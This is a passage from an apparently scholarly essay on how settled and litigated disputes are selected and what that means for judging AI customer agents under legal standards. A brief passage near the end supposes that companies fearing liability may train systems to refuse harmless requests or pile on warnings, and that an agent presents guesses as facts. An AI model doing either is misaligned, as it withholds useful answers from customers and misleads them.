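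Four percent of these cases ended in what the study calls an adjudicated disposition, and 1 percent in summary judgment, a ruling for one side without a trial. Another 20 percent ended in default judgments, which courts enter when the defendant fails to respond. These are legally binding, but they do not clarify what a standard means because nobody has argued over where its line falls. A further 26 percent ended in judgments whose type the records did not specify. A judge therefore weighed both sides' arguments in between about 5 and 31 percent of cases, and the low end seems more likely because so many of the suits were to collect debts.

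The study lists only 10 percent of cases as settled, while a 1992 survey of state courts found 62 percent. Part of the difference must arise because the newer study included small claims and the lower courts. Part may come from how settlements are recorded, since parties who settle often just ask the court to dismiss the case. Dismissals made up 35 percent of the total, so if every dismissal followed a settlement, the settlement rate would be 45 percent.

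Klerman and Lee report that settlement rates outside the United States are often 20 percent or lower. Taiwan is the best documented example. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) studied about half a million observations from Taiwan's civil courts and found a settlement rate below 25 percent, compared with more than 60 percent in American federal courts. They counted court-run mediation and withdrawn suits as settlements, so the true rate may be lower.

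They leave open why so few Taiwanese cases settle, but their account of the courts suggests some reasons. Taiwan has no American-style discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before trial. A lawsuit there is a series of short hearings, with no separate trial that the parties could avoid by settling. The median small claim that ends in a judgment takes 50 days from filing, and the median ordinary case takes 166. Most lawyers charge a flat fee, typically 1,500 to 2,500 dollars for each level of court, and collect it at the start. A client who has already paid has little left to save by settling, and in the models of the 1970s and 1980s that saving is the main reason to settle.

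So the fact that few filed cases end in a judgment is partly specific to the United States. In a system like Taiwan's, most people who sue get a judge's decision, and judgments are rare mainly because few disputes are filed.

### Grievances that never become lawsuits

Court records begin when a case is filed. To find out what happened earlier, the Civil Litigation Research Project telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen households in each of five US federal court districts in January 1980. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) reports the results. Interviewers asked whether anyone in the household had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years. For most kinds, they counted only problems worth at least 1,000 dollars, which was a considerably larger sum then than now.

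Miller and Sarat defined a grievance as a person's belief that they are entitled to something someone else controls. It becomes a claim when the person tells the other party, and a dispute when the other party rejects the claim in whole or in part. In practice, they recorded a dispute if the two sides reached no agreement or reached one only with difficulty. About 42 percent of households had at least one grievance. The table follows 1,000 grievances through the later stages. The consumer column applies the same calculation to the percentages Miller and Sarat published for that group.

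| Stage | All types | Injury or damage | Consumer | Discrimination | After divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grievances | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 873 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 655 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 133 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 20 | 8 | 451 |

Americans with a substantial grievance usually complained, and 68 percent of those who made a claim got some or all of what they asked for. Only one grievance in twenty led to a court filing. If state courts then adjudicated 5 percent of the filings, as the lowest reading of the ten-county study implies, they would decide two or three of every 1,000 grievances. Counting every unspecified judgment as adjudicated would raise that to about fifteen. The two studies are 35 years apart and cover different courts, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

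The differences between types of grievance matter more for legal standards than the average does. Only 23.5 percent of injury claims met resistance, which Miller and Sarat believe is because insurers had routines for paying them. Seven in ten people with a discrimination grievance never made a claim, and most of those who did got nothing. Miller and Sarat suggest that a person refused a job may find it easier to look for another, may fear a reputation as a troublemaker, or may be unsure what the law forbids. Out of every 1,000 post-divorce grievances, 451 reached court, compared with 8 out of every 1,000 discrimination grievances. A small number of discrimination suits is therefore poor evidence that people have few complaints about discrimination.

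The survey recorded what households believed had happened, so it cannot show how many of their grievances a court would have upheld. It missed wrongs that households never noticed and counted grievances against neighbours who had done nothing wrong. It also missed people without telephones, relied on one person to answer for the whole household, and left out the problems of businesses. Interviewers followed up only matters that had ended, which probably lowers the recorded rates of claiming. The 1,000-dollar threshold excludes almost all disputes as small as the one over a 180-dollar battery pack, and the drop from grievances to court filings is presumably steeper for small sums.

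Surveys like this are rare, and without them trends in the courts are hard to interpret, as Cornell law professor Theodore Eisenberg argued in a 2008 paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US agency that runs the national survey of crime victims. Trials in the state courts of the 75 largest counties had fallen from 22,451 in 1992 to 11,908 in 2001, and injury filings had also fallen in the states that kept consistent records. Eisenberg observed that the meaning of falling filings depends on whether the number of injuries is steady, rising or falling. He proposed a regular survey of civil grievances modelled on the one for crime.

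Researchers can use hospital records to find injuries that patients did not notice or complain about. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, doctors reviewed a large sample of records from New York hospitals for 1984 and judged which patients their treatment had injured and whether negligence was the cause. In a 1991 article, *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio and colleagues matched these records with malpractice claims. Very few of the patients whom the reviewers thought negligence had injured made a claim. Most claims came from patients in whose records the reviewers found no negligent injury.

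The poor match between claims and negligence matters as much as the rarity of claims. Negligence often led to no claim, and claims often involved no negligence. If claims were merely rare, courts could still see a small but representative sample of negligence, but the pool of potential trials was already unrepresentative before any cases settled. One weakness of the study is that it relies on reviewers' opinions of medical charts. Records can omit the mistake that matters, and doctors reading the same chart often disagree about whether the care was negligent.

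### Settled and tried cases side by side

Courts rarely have records of the merits of settled cases, but a few studies have found ways to compare those cases with ones that went to trial.

David Studdert and Michelle Mello published the most direct comparison in 2007. They had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including claims that had settled, and decide whether each involved a medical error. Ten percent of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those without one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Klerman and Lee call this study perhaps the best test of whether trials are a fair sample.

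Suppose that 600 of 1,000 malpractice claims involve an error. At these rates, 60 of them go to trial, along with 92 of the 400 claims without an error. Errors are then present in 60 percent of the claims but only 39 percent of the trials, so someone who studied only the trials would wrongly conclude that most claims are baseless. Doctors' better information and their concern for their reputations could each explain why claims without errors go to trial more often.

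The great advantage of this design is that the files allow claims to be compared on their merits. But the comparison uses experts' opinion in place of a jury's verdict, and the two can differ. It also leaves out injured people who never made a claim. In medicine, this means at least two distortions, because many negligent injuries produce no claim, and claims involving an error are less likely than others to reach a courtroom.

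Unusually, some settled cases from thirteenth-century England also have jury verdicts. Victims could prosecute crimes privately, and early in the century they could settle with the accused. Judges later stopped honouring settlements and took a jury's verdict anyway. For a time, the parties presumably did not expect this and kept settling as before. Daniel Klerman used this period in a 2012 study to compare jury verdicts in cases that had settled with verdicts in cases that had not.

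The litigated and settled cases differed greatly, but published accounts conflict about which group had more guilty defendants. Klerman and Lee (2025) report that juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37 percent in the settled ones. Later in the same review, however, they cite the study as evidence that prosecutors had low win rates where a convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the state and so lost more than the prosecutor gained. Chang and Hubbard also take the study to support the prediction that defendants, having more at stake, win more of the cases that do not settle. Their reading and the review's later passage imply that guilty defendants tended to settle, as in the malpractice files, so Klerman and Lee probably transposed the two percentages.

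No modern court offers evidence this clean, because these records include the verdicts that are usually missing. How far the result extends is less clear. The method depends on the parties not expecting the new practice, and a jury of medieval neighbours may have known that the accused had already paid.

Other evidence points to little selection. In their New York study, Helland, Klerman and Lee used confidential closing statements from cases in which the plaintiff's lawyer took a share of the proceeds. These statements recorded both settlements and trial awards. Because plaintiffs who lose at trial get nothing, the researchers multiplied each award by the overall chance of winning. If plaintiffs won 40 percent of trials, an award of 100,000 dollars would count as 40,000. The adjusted awards closely matched the settlements.

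This comparison covers only value, and defendants in cases of equal value can have behaved very differently. A claim with a 90 percent chance of winning 20,000 dollars is worth 18,000 dollars, and so is a claim with an 18 percent chance of winning 100,000 dollars. If claims of the first kind settled and claims of the second kind went to trial, the dollar figures would match, but the courts would still see mostly defendants who had behaved acceptably. The New York data cannot rule this out, because closing statements do not record how careful the defendant was. The finding is evidence against any claim that trials are always the big cases or always the small ones.

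Leandra Lederman found in 1999 that United States Tax Court cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. Priest and Klein's model predicts this, since the costs that the parties save by settling are a smaller share of a larger sum. Such a study is possible because court files record the amounts in tax disputes, but the files do not show who deserved to win the cases that settled. Chang and Hubbard mention a survey in Taiwan in which people were most likely to settle out of court over medium-sized sums, so the relation between stakes and settlement may differ between settings.

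Lederman's evidence suggests that reported tax decisions disproportionately involve large sums. A taxpayer with a small disagreement would therefore find fewer decided cases like his own, whatever the law on the matter.

### Clues from win rates

Most researchers have had no access to settled cases, so they have looked for selection in trial statistics. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel 1993) compares groups of cases, sorted by judge and by subject, that went to trial at different rates. If close cases are the ones that go to trial, plaintiffs should win about 50 percent of trials in groups with low trial rates, while groups with high trial rates could have almost any win rate. Federal data showed this pattern. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about a tenth of cases were tried, and win rates varied widely where the trial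 rate was high.

Waldfogel then fitted Priest and Klein's model to the data to estimate how much each side had at stake and how predictable outcomes were, neither of which can be observed directly. Plaintiffs appeared to have more at stake than defendants in contract and property cases, but less in injury cases. Outcomes appeared least predictable in injury cases, and reasonableness is the standard that governs most claims of careless injury. If the parties and their lawyers find it hard to predict how courts will apply that standard, a wider range of conduct will look like a close case, and an AI system trying to predict a court's view would presumably face the same difficulty.

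Waldfogel did not observe settled cases and inferred what they were like by assuming that people settle in the way Priest and Klein describe. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates of stakes and uncertainty may be wrong too, but the observed pattern in win rates does not depend on it.

Chang and Hubbard applied similar tests in Taiwan, where the courts record the amount at stake in each case. They found that plaintiffs' win rates moved towards 50 percent as trials became rarer. They rejected the prediction, from models in which one side is well informed, that win rates would move away from 50 percent. They consider these results strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

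Chang and Hubbard also describe Cui and Wang's (2017) study of lawsuits against government agencies in China. Plaintiffs won fewer than half of the judged cases, but their win rate was again closer to 50 percent in groups where courts judged a smaller share of cases.

Eisenberg compared win rates across American federal districts and types of case in 1990 and concluded that Priest and Klein's prediction of a 50 percent win rate fails. In a very large set of Japanese decisions on fatal car crashes, Ramseyer and Nakazato found that plaintiffs won about 80 percent. Neither result refutes the prediction, which applies only when the parties have equal stakes and very few disputes go to trial. Gelbach's work implies that this flexibility is also a weakness, because unobserved stakes or information can explain away almost any win rate. Chang and Hubbard dealt with this by assuming in advance that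 such factors did not differ systematically between their groups of cases. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, which their data cannot fully check.

### Inferences that survive selection

The selection of disputes that reach judgment makes decided cases unsuitable for some uses but not others. A reasoned decision keeps its value as a statement of law, however unusual the way the dispute reached the judge. If a court holds that a surgeon who skipped a certain check was negligent, other surgeons learn something about that check, even if a hundred similar cases settled.

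Changes in win rates over time can also carry information about the underlying cases. Siegelman and Donohue studied employment discrimination suits and expected weaker ones to arrive in recessions, when dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs and more reason to sue. Plaintiffs' win rate at trial fell in recessions, whereas it would have stayed the same if selection had erased every trace of the underlying cases. Klerman and Lee know of no other direct test of the claim that win rates carry no information, though they note that many studies have linked outcomes to judges' characteristics, such as race, gender and the president who appointed them. Comparisons between judges require that they receive similar cases, but can then reveal that a standard means different things in different courtrooms. That complicates any attempt to give an AI system one settled meaning.

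The share of trials that defendants lose is a poor guide to how often people break the law, but it can be corrected if someone has reviewed the settled files. In the malpractice example, 60 trials involved an error and 92 did not. One in ten claims with an error reached trial, so each of those trials stands for ten claims. Of the claims without an error, 23 percent reached trial, so each of those trials stands for about 4.3 claims. Multiplying gives the original 600 claims with an error and 400 without. The two trial rates come from the experts' reading of settled files and cannot be worked out from the trials alone.

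The rarer a kind of dispute is at trial, the more claims each trial must represent, so a few unusual cases can distort the estimate badly. With 19 consumer credit trials in a year, one odd verdict would count for hundreds of disputes. Disputes with no chance of reaching trial are left out of the estimate, however many court records are collected, because they produce no decided cases to weight.

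## Field studies of conduct that never reaches a court

A court decision can affect people who never go to court if they change their behaviour because of what a court might do to them. Researchers have looked for this effect by interviewing people who settled disputes, comparing states that changed their law in different years, and tracking employers near one that the government had just penalised. They found clear effects in medicine and workplace safety but hardly any among cattle ranchers. Even where the effects were clear, their size seldom matched the size of the legal penalty.

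### Divorces that no judge decides

Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) named this influence in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*. They thought probably fewer than 10 percent of American divorces involved a contest in court. Judges approved the other couples' agreements with little scrutiny. An uncontested hearing in Connecticut took four minutes on average, and English courts changed where a child lived in only 0.6 percent of uncontested cases. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that the law still mattered to these couples because either spouse could refuse a deal that was worse than the likely result in court.

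One of their examples is a divorcing couple with no children and $10,000 worth of shares. A trial would cost each spouse $1,000, and a court would certainly divide the shares equally. Each would end up with $4,000, so neither will accept less in a settlement, and they will probably agree on $5,000 each. If the law gave the wife 60 percent instead, her minimum would rise to $5,000 and her husband's would fall to $3,000, so even couples who never saw a judge would divide their shares differently.

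The effect is less straightforward when the law is a standard. Most courts awarded custody according to the "best interests of the child", and the result was hard to predict. Suppose each parent has a 50 percent chance of winning custody under this standard. On average that is worth the same as a rule giving each parent half of the child's time, but a parent who dreads losing will accept less than half to avoid the gamble, so the standard favours the parent who is more willing to take risks. Mnookin and Kornhauser add that it also favours the better negotiator, and that people may need a lawyer to learn how strong their position is. The half-and-half rule can work well as a background to bargaining, but they did not recommend it for contested cases, because forcing hostile parents to share a child would probably be disastrous.

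The buyer of the camping shop's battery pack is in a weaker position than the shop. She does not know whether a court would call her reliance on the agent's promise "justified", and she may accept a 40-dollar voucher to end the dispute. The shop faces the same uncertainty, but it handles many complaints and can plan for their average cost.

Mnookin and Kornhauser proposed a framework but did not test it. They conceded that no existing theory of bargaining allowed confident predictions of results, and considered any effect of divorce law on earlier choices, such as whether to marry, speculative. Herbert Jacob's *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* (1992) used interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women. Jacob called the law's effect on negotiations an open question and began with the hypothesis that it depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers take part and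 whom they can ask for information.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers borrowed the older article's title for a much larger test, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). American states had begun, in different years, to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Stevenson and Wolfers compared suicide and family violence in states that had and had not yet adopted this law, and estimated that the change reduced suicide among women by 8 to 16 percent. An abused wife who can leave has more power over her husband even if she stays. However, some of the improvement may have come from marriages that did end. The study is also weaker evidence about standards, because the states changed a fairly clear rule.

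### Expected liability and the sanction multiplier

Bargaining begins once two people have a dispute. To affect what they do before that, the law has to change how much they expect a harmful act to cost them. Economists measure that cost as expected liability, the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount. If an act does 100 in harm and 2 percent of violators have to pay for it, the expected payment is 2. A shop that cares only about money would then not spend 60 on a check that prevents the harm.

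Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter harmful acts, courts should ordinarily award more than compensation if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total payment should equal the harm divided by the probability of liability:

D = H / p = 100 / 0.02 = 5,000

The injurer pays fifty times the harm, made up of 100 in compensation and 4,900 in punitive damages. With a 2 percent chance of having to pay, the expected payment is 100 again, and the shop pays for the check. A hundredfold sanction would be too high, because the shop would then spend 150 to prevent a harm of 100. The 2 percent is only illustrative, though few of the negligent injuries in the New York hospital records led even to a claim.

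American courts do not multiply damages by nearly this much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times compensation would be constitutional. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), it limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of compensation. Under the *Exxon* limit, an injurer who did harm of 100 pays at most 200, so if 2 percent of violators pay, the expected payment is at most 4. Full deterrence would require at least half of violators to pay, or a tenth if punitive damages were nine times compensation.

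The Court in *Exxon* based its limit on the median ratio of punitive damages to compensation in past verdicts. Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers* (2010), object that this has no sound scientific basis. Polinsky and Shavell's formula suggests another objection, since the right multiple depends on how many violators escape, which a median of past verdicts does not measure.

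A negligence standard, which requires only reasonable care, closes some of the gap by itself. Suppose a precaution costs 40 and reduces the expected harm from 100 to 40, and half of those who owe compensation end up paying it. If the law made people pay for all the harm they caused, the precaution would lower the expected payment from 50 to 20, and a purely self-interested person would not spend 40 to save 30. Under a negligence standard, someone who takes the precaution has acted reasonably and owes nothing, so the precaution saves the full 50 and is worth buying. If only 2 percent of those who owed compensation paid it, the precaution would save only 2, and the standard would make no practical difference.

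On these figures nearly everyone should ignore the law of negligence. Doctors clearly do not.

### Doctors' fears and the standard of care

People respond to expected liability according to how probable they believe liability is, and that belief may be far from the truth. Ann Lawthers and colleagues published a survey of New York doctors in 1992, as part of the research that also produced the hospital records. According to LSU Law Center's *Myth 1*, the doctors put their chance of being sued in a given year at 20 percent, when it was closer to 6 percent. The gap was wider in parts of the state with highly publicised malpractice problems. In the formula, overestimating the probability this much has the same effect as tripling the damages.

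Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms*, surveyed doctors across the United States and compared their fear of malpractice lawsuits with more objective measures of risk in each state. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that both generalists and specialists feared lawsuits even where the risk was relatively low, and that laws meant to limit malpractice costs had not reassured them.

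Whether fear of lawsuits changes treatment is harder to establish. For *Defensive Medicine and Medical Malpractice* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, gave doctors written descriptions of patients and asked what they would do and why, without revealing that the study was about malpractice. One patient was a 15-year-old boy with a minor head injury from a skateboard accident. Nearly half of the doctors would have ordered a CT scan, and 45 percent of those gave malpractice as their main reason. Doctors gave that reason much less often in most of the other cases. The report concludes that conscious concern about liability is the main cause of fewer than 8 percent of diagnostic procedures. This figure probably overstates the effect of conscious concern, since experts picked the cases to provoke it, but the method misses habits that began with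 a fear of lawsuits and have since become routine.

*Physicians' personal malpractice experiences are not related to defensive clinical practices* (Glassman, Rolph and colleagues, 1996) bases its finding on a survey of 1,540 doctors. The finding could mean that lawsuits have little effect on treatment, or that doctors who have never been sued are as wary as those who have, because they learn about lawsuits from newsletters and colleagues. The Office of Technology Assessment raises the second possibility, noting that doctors may react as strongly to news of a huge verdict as to their own experience. If so, a few prominent cases could influence a whole profession without making its members more careful in the way the law intends. The skateboarder's doctors were guarding against a rare disaster, and the usual result was a scan the boy did not need.

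A better test is whether doctors change their practice when the legal standard changes. American courts used to compare a doctor with others in the same area. In 1968 the highest court in Massachusetts abandoned this approach in *Brune v. Belinkoff*, a suit over a dose of spinal anaesthetic that was normal in New Bedford but higher than doctors in Boston used. After the decision, Massachusetts doctors had to meet the standard of the average qualified practitioner, regardless of local practice. Other states made similar changes in other years.

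Michael Frakes used this staggered timing in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013). He measured how far each state's use of various treatments and tests differed from the national rate before and after the state adopted a national standard. The gap shrank by 30 to 50 percent. For example, if a state's doctors had performed an operation 30 times per 1,000 people when the national rate was 20, the difference of 10 would have fallen to between 5 and 7. Very few of those operations could ever have led to a judgment. In *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015), Frakes and two co-authors found the same convergence in surgery rates at county level, with a stronger effect in rural counties.

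Frakes also worked with Anupam Jena of Harvard Medical School, and they found that liability had a limited effect on the quality of care. They suggest this is because the law mostly holds doctors to what their profession already does. Caps on damages change how much is owed for a violation, whereas a new national standard changes what counts as one. Frakes and Jena found signs that doctors respond more to a change in the standard. For judging AI by legal standards, this is the most encouraging result in the field evidence, because it suggests that the content of a standard can affect conduct even when the expected payment is small.

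The result has three limits. Frakes found that doctors' practices became more alike with no measurable change in patients' health. The comparison also assumes that states adopting the national standard would otherwise have kept the same distance from the national average as the rest. Most importantly, the standard in these studies was professional custom, and a surgeon in a small town could learn the national custom from journals and conferences without reading any court judgments. AI agents that answer customers have no comparable custom yet, so anyone judging what is reasonable for them has to start from the standard's wording and whatever cases exist.

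### News of a penalty at a neighbouring workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces they regulated. In 2009 the agency began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers with large penalties, but it did not announce the policy publicly. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that most releases covered penalties above a cutoff of 40,000 or 45,000 dollars, depending on the region.

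*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measures the effect of publicity by comparing employers fined just above and just below the cutoff for an OSHA press release, who are otherwise much alike. It counts violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation* (Johnson, 2017) reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at these neighbours, a fall of 73 percent, which implies a drop from about 2.3 violations to about 0.6. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

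Inspectors can record violations only at the workplaces they visit, which might have distorted the count. Johnson therefore also looked at inspections that OSHA made because of a death or other very serious accident. These became less common near the publicised employers, so neighbouring workplaces seem to have become safer, not just better at passing inspections.

Penalties alone cannot explain an effect of this size. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduced the violations recorded at later visits to the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent, so a press release about a neighbour had a larger effect than an inspection. Johnson found that employers improved a great deal after such a press release where unions were strong, even if their own workforce was not unionised, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. Employers apparently feared that workers would use bad publicity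 to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

Johnson's finding supports the idea that one publicised decision can change conduct in many places that no official examines. But the decision had this effect because people read about it and could impose consequences on an employer. If the camping shop lost a case over its battery claims, the shops with most reason to check their own agents would be those whose customers followed such news and could easily buy elsewhere. OSHA's penalties also differ from a negligence judgment because many enforce detailed safety rules that an employer can look up. The owner of a neighbouring business who read that a court had found some reply "unreasonable" would have more trouble working out what to change.

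Inspecting a workplace directly also has an effect, though a smaller one. Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied about 16,000 workplaces with high injury rates, some of which OSHA had chosen at random to inspect. The inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over the next five years, with no detectable harm to the businesses.

### Ranchers and personnel offices

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how neighbours in Shasta County, a cattle-ranching area in northern California, handled the damage done by stray animals. On "open range", a cattle owner was generally not liable when his animals wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land, but where the county had "closed" the range he was strictly liable. Ellickson reported in *Order without Law* (1991) that ranchers did not settle these incidents differently in the two kinds of area, as they should have if they bargained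 with their legal rights in mind. Nearly everyone accepted a local norm that an owner should control his cattle and make good the damage, whatever the law provided. Neighbours very rarely sued. Instead, they kept a rough mental account of favours and injuries, and punished persistent offenders with gossip and sometimes by harming the stray animals.

Many of them also had the law wrong. On open range, people commonly believed that a motorist who hit a cow had to pay for it, but the driver could in fact sue the owner for negligence. Mistakes like this can last for decades if nobody tests them in court, which is one drawback of having few cases. Ellickson attributes the strength of the norms to ranchers meeting each other constantly and expecting to go on doing so, which limits how far his finding extends. An online shop and a customer who buys one battery pack have no such relationship, so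 norms are weaker relative to the law in their dealings.

Companies respond to the law more visibly than ranchers do, but they can also change what it means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers had to prevent it. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. In a 2011 article, Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted these measures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they worked.

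The Supreme Court brought this thinking into sexual harassment law in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998). An employer can defeat some claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The employer's own procedures have thus become part of the test for what is reasonable.

Edelman's finding is a serious problem for using legal standards to judge AI, and the problem gets worse as cases become rarer. AI companies already write policies for their systems and keep records of testing them. If judges see few disputes and have nothing else to go by, they may start to define reasonable care by those policies. Kolt and colleagues favor legal standards largely because of their public origin, and the standards would lose much of that advantage if courts filled them in with company documents.

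### Who feels the pressure when an AI system acts

The studies suggest that people act in the shadow of the law only if they expect a judgment, can roughly forecast it, and would bear the consequences. Doctors expected judgments more often than was warranted. The ranchers could not forecast them, but this mattered little because they followed their own norms. The consequences need not include a court award, since the employers in Johnson's study worried mainly about their own workers.

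An AI agent answering customers does not clearly meet the first condition. A lawsuit over last month's replies would change how it behaves now only if somebody retrained it, changed its instructions or told it about the case. The agent might do better on forecasting, because a system trained on large collections of legal text has processed far more judgments than any rancher has. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to predict what courts would decide, but those predictions would still rely on the unusual disputes that reach judgment. The agent does not meet the third condition at all, because it has no money, licence or career to lose. The shop pays any damages, while the developer of the underlying model, often a different company, did much to shape the agent's conduct through training.

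One reply is that the agent does not need to meet these conditions if the companies behind it do. For example, an employer who expects a penalty for unsafe machinery installs a guard on the machine, and only the employer needs to understand the penalty for the guard to protect workers. Developers and shops can likewise respond to liability by changing a model's training, limiting what it may promise or checking its claims against product data. Companies have changed AI products after lawsuits.

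This reply is stronger when the same error is repeated many times. Suppose a large retailer's agent makes the same false claim to 40,000 customers a year, each loses 100 dollars, and the retailer has to pay 2 percent of them. It expects to pay 80,000 dollars, so a correction costing 50,000 is worth making even without a fiftyfold sanction. A doctor who makes a mistake once has no such incentive. The retailer would still refuse a correction costing 500,000, although the customers are losing four million. If the 40,000 errors are all different and each costs 50 dollars to find, the retailer has no reason to look for them, because it expects to pay only 2 dollars per error.

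The reply is weaker when the company that pays for a fault is not the one that can fix it. The camping shop can correct its product data, but it cannot retrain the model to stop presenting guesses as facts. It can press the developer through a contract or by switching suppliers, but either works only if the shop can tell which model caused the fault.

A company can also reduce its expected liability without reducing harm by making a successful claim less likely, for example by deleting chat records early or sending complaints to private arbitration. Companies that overestimate their legal risk, as the New York doctors did, may instead train a system to refuse harmless requests or add too many warnings to its answers. A customer who asks how long a battery will run her fridge would then get no useful answer, and she probably couldn't sue over it.

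## Theories of law made from a few selected cases

A judgment settles one dispute and adds to the law that later judges have to work with. Judges work out what a standard requires from the disputes that reach them, so the selection of disputes can change what the standard requires. In the 1970s some economists thought this process improved the law without anyone intending it. Later scholars found several ways it could go wrong.

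### Bad rules and repeated lawsuits

The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in the early 1970s that judge-made law tends to be efficient, meaning roughly that it keeps the combined cost of harm and precautions low. He thought judges preferred such results. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed an explanation that does not depend on judges' preferences. According to Depoorter and Rubin's summary in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, people challenge inefficient rules in court more often than efficient ones, so the inefficient rules get more chances to change.

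Suppose that sparks from a railway's engines will burn $3,000 of crops over the coming years. One insurer covers all the crops, and the railway could prevent the fires with a $1,000 guard. A rule that makes the railway pay for fires is efficient, because the railway will then buy the guard. A rule that leaves the loss with the insurer wastes $2,000. Suppose also that the two sides can settle a lawsuit but cannot make a lasting private deal about the guard. A test case costs each side $200, and the court would change whichever rule is in force with probability 0.3.

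If the wasteful rule is in force, the insurer expects to gain 900 from a test case, less 200 in costs, so it will not drop the case for less than 700. The railway expects to lose 300 plus its own 200 in costs, so it will pay at most 500 to settle, and they go to trial. If the efficient rule is in force, the railway is the one that wants a change, but it expects to gain only 100 from a challenge after costs. The insurer would pay up to 1,100 to avoid that trial, so they settle and the rule survives. Litigants therefore keep challenging wasteful rules and rarely challenge efficient ones, even though the judge in this example is equally likely to overturn either.

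In Priest's version, an inefficient rule raises the amount at stake in each dispute, and larger disputes are more likely to reach trial. If the stakes double, a gap half as large between the two sides' estimates is enough to prevent a settlement. This effect does not require an insurer that expects years of future claims.

The mechanism fails if the losses are spread across many people. If the same 3,000 dollars is divided among a thousand uninsured farmers, each loses 3 dollars, so nobody spends 200 on a test case and the wasteful rule stays. According to Depoorter and Rubin, the economist Jack Hirshleifer made the general point in 1982 that lawsuits favour whoever is best able to organise and pay for them. The buyers of the camping shop's battery pack are in the same position as the farmers.

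### Who brings the cases and who hears them

Plaintiffs also choose where to sue. Depoorter and Rubin describe a 2003 model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi in which judges differ in how willing they are to extend legal remedies. A plaintiff with a marginal claim files it before a sympathetic judge or does not file at all, so sympathetic judges write most of the precedents on marginal claims. Later judges start from those precedents, and the law moves towards plaintiffs even if most judges would have ruled the other way.

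Better information can push the law in either direction. *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton, 2005) shows that a legal standard can come to favour one side without any judge intending it. Because well-informed defendants tend to fight only their good cases, the arguments and evidence that shape malpractice law come disproportionately from innocent doctors. An AI developer with the full logs of a disputed conversation could have the same advantage over a customer who has only a screenshot.

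The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who wanted efficient rules would lack the information to write them, because the disputes they see are a small and biased sample. The existing rule can cause part of the bias. Suppose the law requires shops to test the batteries they sell, and a test costs 10 dollars for ninety shops and 500 dollars for the other ten. The ninety comply and never appear in court. Judges see only shops that would pay 500 dollars, and might relax the rule as too expensive, though the average cost is 59 dollars.

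Miceli (2008) modeled selective litigation, judges' biases and precedent together and found that the resulting rules need not be efficient. According to Depoorter and Rubin, bias can block improvement if the share of judges biased against the efficient rule exceeds the share of litigated cases that involve an inefficient one. Suppose 70 of 100 litigated cases concern inefficient rules and 60 percent of judges prefer such rules. If judges always rule as they prefer, 28 of the 70 inefficient rules become efficient and 18 of the 30 efficient ones become inefficient, so the law still improves. If 80 percent of judges prefer inefficient rules, 14 rules become efficient and 24 become inefficient, so the law gets worse. Stronger adherence to precedent slows the change in both examples but does not reverse it.

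Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer (2007) were more hopeful about biased judges. In their model, a judge who dislikes a precedent cannot discard it but can hold that a new fact makes the present case different. Suppose a court has held shops liable for false battery figures from a chat agent. A judge friendlier to business might add an exception where the product page showed the right figure next to the chat. She may be acting from bias, but the rule now depends on a relevant fact that it previously ignored. In a companion paper, they let judges overrule precedents outright, and the law became unstable and rarely settled on efficient rules.

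Two decades after his original article, Rubin (1998) conceded in an encyclopedia entry, *Judge Made Law*, that the evolutionary models had not explained why judge-made law would be efficient. The mechanism he described in 1977 still puts pressure on bad rules, but only on those that cost somebody enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

### The case in front of the judge

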